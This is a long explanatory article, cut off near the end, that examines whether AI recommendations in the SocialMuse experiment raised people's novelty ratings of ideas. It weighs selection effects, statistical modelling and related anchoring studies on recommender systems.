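# How AI recommendations can change people's judgements of novelty without their noticing

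## What a novelty judgement is and how a recommendation might change it

Baten, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks* that people rated an idea as slightly more novel when an AI system had recommended its author to them. Participants rated only other people's ideas, so the finding doesn't show whether recommendations affect how people judge their own.

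A recommendation is a system's signal that an item or a person deserves attention, with or without a stated reason. Social networks recommend people to follow, and shops and video sites recommend things to buy or watch. SocialMuse, the system in Baten and colleagues' experiment, had the less common purpose of helping people come up with better ideas, by suggesting whose ideas to read next. The rise in novelty ratings was a side result, which the researchers took as a sign that people may not always realise how AI systems affect them. The ratings alone don't establish this, because the experiment did not measure what anyone noticed.

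### New compared with what

A novelty rating is a person's score for how new or unusual an idea seems, which depends on what that person already knows. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) built this into their question in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* by asking people to score ideas for student products "relative to other products you have seen". Two people who have seen different products can give the same idea different scores without either being wrong. Similarly, most people will find the idea of breaking up a brick to make dye odd, but a painter who has been grinding brick dust into pigment for years will find it stale.

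Software's novelty scores also depend on the text it was trained on. Beaty, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* that computer models of word meaning score novelty differently, partly because one was trained on textbooks and another on film subtitles.

Novelty ratings therefore can't be checked against a correct answer. If someone gives the dye idea a 4 out of 5 after seeing a recommendation, nobody can show that it should have been a 3. A researcher can, however, compare ratings of the same idea with and without the recommendation. A gap suggests that the recommendation, or something that came with it, affected the ratings, but it doesn't show which rating was better.

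### Three ways to score a use for a brick

The dye idea is an answer to the Alternate Uses Test, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford created in 1960. Test-takers see the name of an everyday object and have a few minutes, often three, to list uses for it other than the ordinary one. Psychologists use the test to study divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to a question that has no single right one. The brick is a standard object, and it was among the 13 that Beaty and colleagues kept when they narrowed 46 objects down to those that gave the most consistent scores.

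Baten and colleagues took their objects from Guilford's test, a shoe and a wooden pencil among them. They first recorded the ideas of one group of people, the peers, and then showed those ideas to the participants, who rated them. (Their own names for the two groups are "alters" and "egos".)

When asked for uses for a brick, test-takers tend to give similar answers. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes two big clusters, building things and weighing things down, and gives dye and a game of "extreme Jenga" as examples of answers outside them. Even good test-takers give some answers in these clusters. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reprints the brick answers of its two top-ranked humans, and one list begins with a rustic paperweight and a boho door stop, both from the weighing-down cluster.

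The oldest way to score such answers is to ask people to rate them. In *A snapshot of creativity*, Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009) had three assistants rate more than 3,200 uses for a brick and a knife from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative"). The assistants were told to look for answers that were uncommon, remote and clever. Creativity in that sense is broader than novelty, and some researchers score the two separately. The judges in *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* gave each use for a brick separate scores for creativity, novelty and usefulness.

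Raters may also get a rubric. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reprints one that bases each score on how far a use is from known uses. For a book, reading scores 1, keeping papers from blowing away scores 2, a plate scores 3 and a roof tile scores 5. The plate gets only a 3 because people often use books as coasters. Baten and colleagues gave their participants a plainer scale, from 1 for "not novel" to 5 for "highly novel", which left participants to decide more of the standard themselves.

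Researchers measure rarity by pooling everyone's answers and counting how many people gave each one. In the strictest version, an answer gets a point only if no one else gave it. Counting still takes judgement, since somebody has to decide whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same idea. The bigger problem, as Silvia and colleagues explain, is that the score depends on the size of the pool. Among 20 people most answers are unique, but if 200 more take the test, many of those answers stop being unique although nothing about them has changed.

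According to the online supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, a review of scoring methods, a sample needs at least 200 people to show that an answer given by 2% of them really falls below a 5% cut-off. Baten and colleagues counted an idea as non-redundant if only one of the 18 participants in a network submitted it. This measure works for comparing networks of equal size, but it shows little about how rare an idea is in the world.

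Semantic distance needs neither judges nor a pool of answers. A program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that it derives from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. With θ as the angle between the vector for the object and the vector for the proposed use,

semantic distance = 1 − cos θ.

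*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to throw tennis balls for a dog. The angle between the vectors for the object and the proposed use is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.37, so the distance between them (one minus the cosine) is 0.63. For comparison, "coffee" is 0.46 from "drink" and 0.93 from "write".

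Baten and colleagues computed their distances with SemDis, a free tool that Beaty and Johnson (2020) built from five such models of word meaning and described in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*. In a sample of 171 people, the factor shared by the five models correlated at 0.91 with the factor shared by four human raters. That figure comes from a statistical model that removes the peculiarities of individual raters and text collections, and it reflects differences between people more than between individual answers. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.20 between semantic distance and human ratings, compared with 0.81 for Ocsai, a language model trained on thousands of human ratings. Open Creativity Scoring, a website that offers both methods, now lists semantic distance as a legacy option.

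The three measures often disagree. The supplement to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* applies them all to one set of made-up answers, for a cardboard box this time. Four of the answers show the problem:

| Use for a cardboard box | Share of people who gave it | Semantic distance | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool to measure a room | 0.7% | 0.747 | 5 |
| Basketball hoop | 0.7% | 0.924 | 3 |
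| Lampshade | 4.9% | 0.866 | 4 |
| Chair | 20.3% | 0.910 | 2 |

The measuring tool has the top rating and is as rare as an answer can be in that sample of 143, yet it has the shortest semantic distance on the list. The chair, which one person in five thought of, is semantically further from the box than the lampshade is. The measures also disagree in real data. Moon and colleagues compared how far each answer lay outside the usual clusters with an automatic originality score. In the unusual-uses task, human answers that lay further out scored as more original, but the relation was slightly negative for answers written by an AI model.

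Putting the word "recommended" next to the name of the person who suggested dye can change the idea's rating, but not its rarity or its semantic distance from "brick". Baten and colleagues used rarity and semantic distance to score what participants produced, and ratings to record what participants thought of their peers' ideas. If the same idea gets a higher rating beside a recommendation, the explanation must lie with the rater or the circumstances of the rating, since the idea itself hasn't changed.

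### Priming, anchoring and processing fluency

Baten and colleagues describe their participants as "primed" by the recommendations. Priming is a change in how a person processes or judges something because of what they encountered just before it or alongside it. Someone who has just read the word "doctor", for example, tends to recognise the word "nurse" slightly faster. The term is broad, and applying it here attributes the result to the recommendation but explains little about how the recommendation affected the rating. In the experiment, the recommendation came with one of two reasons, "Recommended for better inspiration" or "Recommended for reducing idea redundancy". The word "inspiration" may have put readers in the mood to be inspired, but the reason about redundancy could just as well have worked as a hint that few other people would have similar ideas.

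Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to shift towards a value seen beforehand. People who are first asked whether a brick weighs more or less than ten kilograms tend to give a higher estimate of its weight than people who are first asked about one kilogram. The reasons that SocialMuse displayed contained no numbers, so anchoring in this strict sense probably had little effect. A system that displayed its own novelty score beside each idea, say 4.6 out of 5, could anchor people's judgements.

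Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. People can mistake this ease for a quality of the thing itself. For example, a sentence may seem truer in clear print than in faint print. (Creativity researchers also use "fluency" in an unrelated sense, for the number of ideas a person produces.) A recommendation might lead someone to read a peer's ideas more attentively, which might make the ideas easier to take in. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower a novelty rating, because the reader could mistake the ease for quality or for familiarity, and an idea that feels familiar ought to seem less new.

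### What a person can fail to notice

Influence is unnoticed when a person does not recognise its effect on their judgement, even if the cause was in plain view. This can happen in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A participant may look straight at the list of ideas and miss that the system has recommended their author. Or she may see the recommendation but not realise that it affected her; if someone asks why she gave the dye idea a 4, she talks about the dye. Or she may accept that it affected her but be wrong about how much, or in which direction. She might suspect that the recommendation has made the idea look better than it is, take a point off to be safe, and give a lower rating than she would have given without the recommendation.

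A more prominent label would help only the participant who missed the cue. A general warning that recommendations can sway people might help the one who saw it and thought nothing of it, but it would not tell her how large a correction to make. Baten and colleagues had participants write down why they chose to follow particular peers, but not how they arrived at their ratings, so these reasons don't show whether participants were aware of influences on their ratings. Psychologists have long disputed whether people can report such influences accurately at all.

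### What a higher rating can mean

Suppose a participant would have given the dye idea a 3, but gives it a 4 when the recommendation is on the screen. Her impression may have changed, so that the idea seems fresher to her than it otherwise would have. Or her impression may be the same, but she now believes that fewer people would have thought of dye than she had supposed, because a system with access to many people's ideas has singled out this author. Or her impression and belief may both be the same, and she has become a little more generous about what earns a 4, perhaps because it feels awkward to give a middling mark to someone the system has just recommended.

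How raters use a scale can change their scores a lot. Domanti and colleagues compared scores for the same 4,813 answers from two trained human raters and from ChatGPT-4o, an AI model given the same instructions. The humans gave 94% of their scores as 2 out of 5. ChatGPT-4o used a finer scale, which the researchers later converted to the same five points, and no single value accounted for more than a fifth of its scores. Some of this difference may reflect real disagreement about the ideas, but much of it could come from different habits about when to give a score away from the middle or bottom of a scale.

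The effect in the 2024 experiment was 0.042 of a point, small enough that a slight change in any of the three could produce it. Asking the participant to guess how many people in a hundred would name the same use could help to tell them apart, because a changed belief should lower her guess and extra generosity with marks should not affect it. A single rating from 1 to 5 can't separate them, which leaves room for two rival explanations of the result. The recommendation may bias people automatically, making an idea shown beside it seem more novel whether or not the recommendation carries any useful information. Or people may treat the recommendation as evidence about the idea and reasonably raise their rating in response.

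## The experiment in which recommended ideas were rated more novel

Automatic bias and reasonable inference could both explain how a recommendation raises a rating, but it is uncertain whether the recommendations did so here. SocialMuse chose peers for each participant partly by comparing their ideas with hers, so the ideas of the peers it chose may simply have been newer to her.

### Five rounds with the same six peers

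Baten and colleagues recruited 420 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran ten trials, each with its own 6 peers, 18 participants who received recommendations and 18 control participants who did not. They assigned the roles at random.

The peers listed unusual uses for five everyday objects, with three minutes for each object. The participants later worked through the same objects, one per round. In each round, a participant listed her own uses for the object, read the lists of the two peers she was following, and added any further ideas those lists prompted. She then saw the ideas of all six peers, rated the novelty of each idea from 1 to 5, and chose two peers to follow in the next round. Control participants did the same without advice about whom to follow.

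Participants had some reason to read carefully, because they had to justify their choice of peers in writing every round and take a memory test at the end. The five people in each trial with the most non-redundant ideas earned a $5 bonus. But the bonus depended on participants' own ideas, so they lost no money by rating their peers' ideas hastily.

Human coders and software, not the participants, scored the novelty of the participants' own ideas. The researchers suggest consent mechanisms for systems like SocialMuse, but they did not measure whether participants noticed any influence on their ratings.

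A recommendation could have changed a participant's ratings only if it appeared before she finished rating. Baten and colleagues write that the recommendations "on the screen" primed participants, and they treat rating and choosing as one stage, in which participants rated the ideas before submitting their choices. This puts the recommendation in view during the rating. A screenshot of the rating page would show how prominent it was and whether it appeared beside the ideas or only beside the buttons for following people.

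### How SocialMuse chose two peers out of six

SocialMuse uses a statistical model to predict how many new ideas a person will add to her group's pool in the next round. An idea counts as new if none of the participants who went through the network before her had submitted it. Finding new ideas gets harder as the pool fills up. In the experiment, participants added about 0.13 fewer new ideas per round for each person who had gone through the network before them, so the eighteenth participant could expect to add about two fewer per round than the first.

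The researchers trained the model on data from 360 people in three of their earlier experiments, which used the same objects in the same order. The model uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. When tested on people whose data was not used in training, it explained about a third of the variation in scores and was off by 1.44 ideas on average. Control participants in the new experiment added about 2.5 new ideas per round, so its predictions were rough.

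SocialMuse tried all 15 possible pairs of the six peers (6 × 5 ÷ 2). For each pair, it added the two links to a copy of the network, worked out what the participant's situation would then be, and predicted her score. It recommended the pair with the highest predicted score.

The model's inputs fell into two groups. The researchers called one group semantic, and it covered the content of people's ideas:

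- how varied the participant's own ideas were, and how varied the peers' ideas were;
- how far the participant's ideas lay from each peer's, and how far the two peers' ideas lay from each other's;
- how many of the two peers were of a different gender from the participant.

The other group described the network, for example how unevenly followers were spread across the peers and how many other participants drew on the same peers. The two groups reflect aims that can conflict. A participant benefits from reading good ideas she hasn't thought of, but if everyone reads the same ones, many people will produce the same follow-ups.

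Some inputs, such as the variety of the participant's own ideas and the number of people already in the network, were the same for all 15 pairs. They helped predict how well she would do, but they could affect the choice between pairs only by changing the weight given to the inputs that differed. Those were the peers' ideas, how far those ideas were from hers, the peers' gender, and who else was following the peers.

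SocialMuse also showed a reason for its choice. It used SHAP values, which split a prediction into each input's contribution, and picked the input whose contribution to the winning pair differed most from its average contribution to the other 14. If that input was semantic, the participant saw "Recommended for better inspiration"; otherwise, the message was "Recommended for reducing idea redundancy". These messages only loosely described what the model computed. Because the researchers classed gender as a semantic input, "better inspiration" could in principle have meant that the peers were of a different gender from the participant.

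The semantic inputs most often determined the recommendations when about eight participants had joined a network, and the network inputs became the main influence as it grew. Two participants with similar tastes could therefore see different recommendations, with different reasons displayed, because one had joined earlier.

The recommendations helped people come up with ideas. Participants who received them added 0.46 more new ideas per round than control participants, an increase of about 18%. Each group of 18 produced about 64 distinct ideas per round, compared with 55 in the control groups. The exact counts depend on how finely coders divide ideas. Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) reused 5,703 ideas from the experiment to test automatic rarity scoring in *MUSESCORER*, and found that one human coder had sorted them into about 400 groups per object and another into about 231. The comparison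 between groups is still fair because recommendations were assigned at random. However, SocialMuse did not choose which peers to recommend at random, and the rating result depends on that choice.

### A rise of 0.042 points

Baten and colleagues looked only at participants who received recommendations, and compared ratings of the same idea from those who had its author recommended to them and those who did not. Ideas from recommended peers scored 0.042 points higher, on a baseline of 3.18. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 0.013, and the p-value was 0.00099. A gap this large would be very unlikely if recommended and other ideas got the same ratings and the statistical model were right, but the p-value does not explain why the ratings differed.

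The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.042 ± 1.96 × 0.013 = about 0.017 to 0.067.

The estimate of 0.042 is about 1% of the four-point range of the scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Participants could give only whole numbers, and the average would rise by this much if one rating in 24 went up by a point and the others stayed the same. At the ends of the interval, it would be one rating in 60 or one in 15.

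The analysis covered about 31,600 ratings by 180 people, or roughly 176 each. If about a third of these were for recommended peers, as two out of six would suggest, the typical participant gave one extra point to two or three ideas over the whole session. She could easily fail to notice this. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, as is common on five-point scales, the effect would be about 0.04 standard deviations, a fifth of what psychologists conventionally call small. Averaging over so many ratings can still detect an effect of this size.

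A simple average would also mislead, however. Some ideas are better than others, some raters are more generous, and SocialMuse may have recommended the better peers more often. The researchers therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which amounts to this:

rating = 3.18 + 0.042 (if recommended) + idea + rater + peer + leftover variation.

The terms for idea, rater and peer are adjustments that the model estimates from the data. A hamster bed made from a shoe might get +0.6 because most people find it novel, and a strict rater might get −0.4. The model estimates how much the recommendation adds after allowing for these differences.

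The model treats the adjustments as random effects, which means that it pulls each one part of the way towards zero to limit the influence of a few ratings. If the hamster bed's true advantage is 0.6, the model's estimate might be only 0.5. When SocialMuse recommends people with good ideas more often, some of the missing 0.1 can end up in the estimated effect of the recommendation. Fixed effects would avoid this problem because they give each idea its own constant and compare only ratings of the same idea. This reanalysis would need only the ratings and a record of who was recommended to whom.

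The interval may also be too narrow. A participant typically rated about six ideas by each peer in each round, and the recommendation applied to all six or to none. If one peer's way of thinking about shoes seems fresh to her, all six ratings may rise together, but the model treats them as independent after its adjustments. If the leftover variation in those six ratings has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error should be about 0.016 and the interval about 0.011 to 0.073. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 0.002 to 0.082, barely excluding zero. The true correlation could be near zero, in which case the published interval is about right.

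### Why the recommended ideas may really have been newer

Baten and colleagues argue that they can test for a causal effect because participants all saw the same ideas but received different recommendations. This addresses the concern that recommended peers had better ideas in general, apart from the small leak just described. But SocialMuse may still have matched participants with peers whose ideas they would have found especially new anyway.

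Two participants in the shoe round might see a peer suggest a hamster bed. The first has already listed that use herself, so she gives it a 2. The second has only thought of doorstops and flower pots, and gives it a 4. SocialMuse has compared both participants' lists with the peer's, and the second participant's list differs more from it. If SocialMuse tends to recommend peers whose lists differ more from a participant's own, it is more likely to recommend this peer to the second participant. The recommendation would then be associated with a higher rating even if neither participant looked at it.

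This is a selection effect, a difference that arises because the algorithm chose certain items for certain people. The model's adjustments can't remove it because there is only one for each idea, such as the hamster bed, across all raters, one for each participant across all ideas, and one for each peer. The model has no term for how new a particular peer's ideas are to a particular participant.

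The timing makes the problem worse. SocialMuse chose which peers to recommend for the next round using distances between the lists from the round just ending, the same lists the participant was rating. If it had used only older lists about other objects, a peer's distance from the participant might have had little to do with the ideas she was rating.

A little selection would be enough to produce the whole result. If recommended peers had one more idea in every 24 that was new enough to the participant to earn an extra point, the gap would be about 0.042.

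Gender could also contribute, since it was one of the candidate inputs. In one of the experiments that supplied SocialMuse's training data, Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2021), in *Cues to gender and racial identity reduce creativity in diverse social networks*, found that the peers' ideas were more alike within a gender than between genders. The test compared the ideas of 12 peers, so the finding may not hold for people in general. Where it holds, recommending someone of a different gender would also tend to introduce less familiar ideas.

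By the rating stage, a participant had also already read the lists of the two peers she was following, while the other four lists were new to her. Someone who took SocialMuse's advice in one round, and got the same advice again, would have been rating recommended ideas she had already read. They might have seemed stale to her, or she might have thought more highly of them because they had just helped her. An analysis of the ratings should account for whom each participant was following at the time.

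The selection effect may have been small, and it may not have raised the ratings at all. Baten and colleagues had a theoretical reason to favour distant peers, because unfamiliar ideas should help people reach thoughts they would not have had alone. But distance was only one of many inputs, and network inputs determined many of the recommendations. A model trained on past performance may also have learned that moderately distant peers work best. If it sometimes recommended peers whose ideas were close to the participant's, the selection effect would have lowered the ratings and hidden part of a real influence on people's judgements.

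The displayed reasons offer a rough clue about whether selection by distance contributed to the gap. If it did, the gap should be larger for peers "recommended for better inspiration" than for those recommended to reduce redundancy, because selection by distance should matter more when a semantic input decided the recommendation. But a larger gap for "inspiration" would not prove that selection contributed, because the two phrases might also influence people differently.

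One improvement is to adjust separately for each pair of participant and peer. Ahmed and Baten (2026), in *From semantic memory to collective creativity*, did something similar in a computer simulation. Agents searched networks of concepts for ideas and passed on the links they had found. The researchers measured how much an agent gained from another's ideas, controlling for which agent gave and which received, and allowing for results from the same pair tending to be similar. Agents gained more when their own search had overlapped less with the other agent's.

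In the 2024 data, adjusting for the pairing would mean checking whether a participant rated a peer's ideas higher in rounds when SocialMuse recommended that peer than in rounds when it didn't. That would remove the effect of anything constant about the pair, such as a difference in gender or a general difference in how they think, but not the effect of differences that depend on the object. A peer might think much as the participant does about pencils but very differently about shoes, and SocialMuse's recommendations could reflect that. The analysis would therefore also need to include the distance between their lists in each round.

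### Two ways to separate influence from selection

The 180 control participants are a useful comparison group because they rated the same peers' ideas without seeing any recommendations. A researcher could run SocialMuse on their data to find the peers it would have recommended to each of them, then check whether they rated those peers' ideas differently from the rest. Any difference would have to come from selection or some other feature of the data.

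If the control participants also rated the would-be recommended ideas about 0.042 higher, there would be no evidence that showing the recommendation affected ratings. If their gap was close to zero, selection would be an unlikely explanation for the published difference. If their gap was 0.03, the best estimate of the recommendation's own effect would be the remaining 0.012, much smaller than the published 0.042.

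This check might not be decisive. If the gap in the control group has the same standard error as the published one, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 0.018. Even if influence accounted for the whole 0.042, the check would have only about a 63% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. It would be more useful for detecting a large selection effect than for measuring a small influence.

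The groups also became more different over time, as the treated participants followed their recommendations and their networks became less concentrated on a few popular peers. The first round gives the cleanest comparison because nobody had yet followed a recommendation, but it contains only a fraction of the ratings. The researchers published their code and processed data but withheld the raw text of the ideas because the test is copyrighted. Without that text, anyone reconstructing the recommendations would need the distances that SocialMuse computed from it.

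A new experiment could avoid the problem by recommending peers at random. Some recommended peers would still have ideas that were unusually new to the participant, but so would some of the peers who weren't recommended, and the differences would even out over many ratings. With as many ratings as the original and the same standard error, the new experiment would have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.042.

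If recommendations were random, the reasons displayed with them would no longer be true. Instead, SocialMuse could choose two peers as usual, and each round could be randomly assigned to show or hide the choice before the participant rates. Every recommendation shown would then be genuine, and the comparison would be between ratings of SocialMuse's picks when participants had seen the choice and when they had not. This uses fewer of the ratings, because the main comparison leaves out the four unpicked peers. By a rough calculation from the published standard error, this design would need about 360 participants, twice the number who received recommendations in 2024, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.042. Both designs would need more participants if ratings of the same peer's ideas are correlated.

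Either experiment would show whether displaying the recommendation changes ratings, but not how it does so. A participant may decide to follow a recommended peer and then rate his ideas as more novel to fit that choice, especially when she knows she will have to justify it in writing. The recommendation would then have raised her ratings without making the ideas seem any newer to her. Asking some participants to rate ideas without choosing anyone to follow would test this.

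### Earlier and later work by the same researchers

The 2024 study seems to have remained a preprint. In late March 2026, the page *Raiyan Abdul Baten* on the computer science bibliography dblp listed no journal or conference version, and the laboratory's own list, *Publications*, also gives it as a preprint. Neither lists a replication of the rating result. Bangash and colleagues returned to the data to study how rare the ideas were and how to count them automatically, so their work doesn't help determine what caused the higher ratings.

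The closest thing to a replication of this experiment came two years before it. *Novel idea generation in social networks* (Baten, Aslin and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of task, with six peers per trial and novelty ratings from 1 to 5, but showed participants each peer's follower count instead of recommending anyone. The researchers randomly assigned 312 participants to four conditions. One group saw no follower counts, and another saw the true ones. For the third group, the researchers swapped the counts of the most popular peers with those of moderately popular peers. For the fourth, they reversed the whole ranking, so that the least popular peers appeared to be the most popular.

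Everyone in a condition saw the same counts for the same peers, so an algorithm could not have matched peers to participants who would find their ideas new. A peer's ideas tended to get higher ratings in conditions where the peer's displayed count was higher, but the correlation was only 0.11 (p = 0.04). Displayed popularity correlated much more strongly with whom people chose to follow (0.52).

The evidence on ratings may be even weaker than the p-value suggests. The published figures fit an analysis of 360 differences, one for each combination of 24 peers, five rounds and three comparisons between conditions. The third comparison adds no new information, because the difference between conditions A and C can be calculated from the differences between A and B and between B and C. An analysis that allowed for this would probably give a higher p-value.

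The 2022 result makes it more plausible that something displayed next to a person's ideas can change how novel those ideas seem. We can't use it to work out how much of the 0.042 came from SocialMuse's recommendations. Unlike SocialMuse's short reasons, a follower count could work as an anchor, and it seems to reflect what other people thought of the peer.

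## The view that recommendations bias perception automatically

Changing the follower count beside a peer's ideas may have changed how novel those ideas seemed, and SocialMuse's recommendations may have done the same. One explanation is that such cues work automatically, meaning that they shift a rating without the rater deciding to take them into account, and would do so even if she knew they carried no information. Baten and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they write that recommendations can "bias people's perception of idea novelty".

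Several features of the SocialMuse experiment support the view that recommendations bias perception automatically. Participants could read the ideas themselves, so they didn't need help to know what the ideas were. They earned nothing by agreeing with SocialMuse. The average shift was also small, an extra point on two or three ideas out of about 176, which looks more like a slight bias than a decision to trust the system. Someone who had concluded that recommended peers had fresher ideas would probably have raised more of her ratings. However, the average would also be small if a few participants raised many ratings and most raised none.

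### From the cue to the rating

The automatic explanation has four steps. A participant is rating uses for a shoe, and SocialMuse has recommended the peer who suggested a hamster bed. First, the recommendation draws her attention to that peer's list. Second, the good points of a hamster bed come to mind more readily than what makes it ordinary, so she thinks of how snugly the toe would fit a hamster rather than how often people keep pets in old boxes. Third, this makes the idea easy to take in. Fourth, she mistakes that ease for a quality of the idea and gives it a 4.

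The first and least controversial step in this view is that a recommendation can work as a nudge by making some options more noticeable than others. Jesse and Jannach (2020) make this point in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, a survey of nudges, which are features of a display that steer people's choices without taking any options away.

Recommending some options can also make people neglect others. In *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018) had 80 volunteers install a browser extension that controlled which websites appeared when they opened a new tab. For two months, it switched every five days between their most visited sites, their least visited sites, the browser's usual selection and a blank page. The average volunteer visited 15% more different websites with the blank page than with the usual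 selection, and nobody visited fewer. The researchers compare this to part-set cueing, in which people who see some of the words from a list they have learned recall fewer of the others. The comparison is imperfect because people's browsing was about as varied with their least visited sites as with a blank page, which suggests that which sites appeared mattered more than whether any did.

Visiting a website is very different from rating an idea, but the experiment suggests another explanation for the 0.042-point gap between recommended and unrecommended peers. If the recommendation drew attention away from the other four peers, it may have lowered the ratings of their ideas while raising those of the recommended ideas little or not at all. The control participants' ratings of the same ideas could help show whether the gap came from higher ratings for recommended peers, lower ratings for the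 others, or both.

The second step resembles a common explanation of anchoring, which is that an anchor makes people retrieve knowledge that fits it. *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, lists this as one of several explanations. For example, someone who considers whether a brick weighs more than ten kilograms thinks about heavy bricks. In the same way, "Recommended for better inspiration" might lead a participant to look for whatever is inspiring in a peer's list.

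Even a trivial reason for a recommendation may influence people. *From latent factors to language* (2025), a study of explanations for film recommendations, bases a hypothesis on the "because effect", in which people are more likely to comply with a request if it comes with a reason, even a trivial one. SocialMuse's two stock phrases were weak reasons, but they might still have had some effect. However, complying with a request is different from finding an idea new. SocialMuse also always gave a reason, so the experiment can't show what effect a recommendation without one would have had.

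### Why processing fluency is a poor fit

The problem with the last two steps is that ease can feel like familiarity. These participants were rating novelty, so a sense of having heard of the hamster bed before should have lowered its rating. This problem wouldn't arise if they were rating how much they liked or believed something, because familiar things tend to seem more pleasant and more true.

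It is also unclear how a recommendation would make an idea easier to take in. Clear print makes a sentence easier to read by changing how it looks. SocialMuse's recommendations did not change the ideas, and the displayed reasons did not mention shoes or hamsters. A recommendation could lead a participant to read an idea twice, which would make it easier to take in but also more familiar. If fluency played any part in the experiment, it may well have lowered the ratings of recommended ideas while something else raised them.

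The bias could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a person affects judgements of their particular qualities. A teacher who likes a pupil, for example, may mark the pupil's handwriting generously. SocialMuse recommended people rather than individual ideas, so a halo effect could extend to everything a recommended peer had written. The effect also doesn't depend on ease or familiarity, because a participant who thinks well of a peer can judge that peer's ideas a little more kindly without either.

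Closer attention could raise the ratings without a halo, but it should raise them more for unusual ideas than for dull ones, whereas a halo should raise both. A participant who reads a list carefully may notice what is unusual about the hamster bed, but she may also notice that the next idea is an ordinary doorstop. A researcher could check for this pattern in the existing data, because the control participants' ratings show which ideas people found novel without a recommendation. The check would work best for ideas in the middle of the scale, since an idea that already gets a 5 cannot be rated higher.

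The memory test at the end of the experiment could also help separate the two explanations. If recommendations draw attention, participants should remember more ideas from recommended peers, whereas a halo gives no reason to expect this. The comparison would have to account for the extra time participants spent with a recommended peer's ideas after following him. A new experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly by also asking how useful or how funny each idea is, since a halo should raise those ratings too.

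### What happens when researchers change the prediction

Anchoring experiments provide better evidence that displays can bias ratings, because researchers choose the displayed value themselves. This avoids the selection problem in the SocialMuse result.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic experiments for testing AI simulations of human participants, describes how Jacowitz and Kahneman measured anchoring in 1995. They had 53 students estimate 15 uncertain quantities, and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers for each quantity as low and high anchors. Another 103 students then judged whether the true figure was above or below one of these anchors before making their own estimates. Their estimates moved towards the anchors for all 15 quantities.

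A student in that experiment could have taken the anchor as a hint, since it was a believable value. But Adomavicius and colleagues recount another experiment, in which people thought of the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid on products. People with higher numbers bid 60% to 120% more. It is hard to see this as a sensible use of information, because nobody believes that a product's worth is related to a bidder's social security number.

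Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, looked for a similar effect in recommender systems. They had people re-rate films while the system displayed a prediction of each person's rating. Without a prediction, people's new ratings were highly consistent with their old ones. With one, their ratings tended to move towards it, whether or not it was accurate. The researchers had raised some predictions and lowered others, and these changes carried no information about the film or the viewer. But the viewers were rating from memory, and someone who can't remember whether she thought a film deserved three or four stars might reasonably go with the prediction.

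In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by asking people for ratings straight after they had watched or read something. In the first of three experiments, about 200 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy. Most of them saw a message with the rating that a recommender system supposedly expected them to give. The researchers had made this rating up, choosing 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5 at random. Among people who saw a confident message before the episode, those shown the high number gave an average rating of 3.48 and those shown the low number gave 2.78. People who saw no number gave 3.22. The 0.70 gap between the high and low groups is about 0.7 standard deviations.

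The second experiment used a working recommender system and a range of programmes. The researchers showed some viewers the system's real prediction and others the same prediction with 1.5 points added or taken away. To compare people who had watched different programmes, they calculated

rating drift = the viewer's rating − the system's unaltered prediction.

Average drift was +0.40 after a raised prediction and −0.12 after a lowered one. The displayed number contained some real information about the viewer's taste, but the researchers' adjustment did not, and that adjustment produced the gap of 0.52. Drift was almost the same among viewers who saw the real prediction (0.13) and those who saw none (0.14), so displaying a prediction did not in itself make people more generous. However, with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected an effect as small as 0.042.

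In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each of them saw predictions with alterations of several sizes:

| Change to the displayed prediction | Average rating drift |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |
| No prediction displayed | −0.04 |

Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point that the researchers added or took away. The correlation between alteration and drift averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 for one person to 0.87 for another, so some people's ratings hardly moved or even moved the other way. The effect was weaker for television than for jokes. A three-point difference on the screen produced gaps of 0.70 and 0.52 in the first two experiments, or about 0.23 and 0.17 per point.

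These shifts are much larger than the one in the SocialMuse experiment. At the rate for jokes, raising a displayed prediction by 0.12 points would move ratings by 0.042. A recommendation with no number could therefore be a very weak anchor and still account for the whole SocialMuse result.

### Whether the prediction changes the experience or the score

A cue should bias perception only if it arrives before or during the experience. Adomavicius and colleagues tested this in the first experiment by showing some viewers the made-up number only after the episode had ended. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.55 for these viewers and 0.70 for those who saw the number first, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. A number shown after the episode can't have changed how funny it seemed while people were watching, so it must have affected them later,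 when they were remembering the episode or choosing a score.

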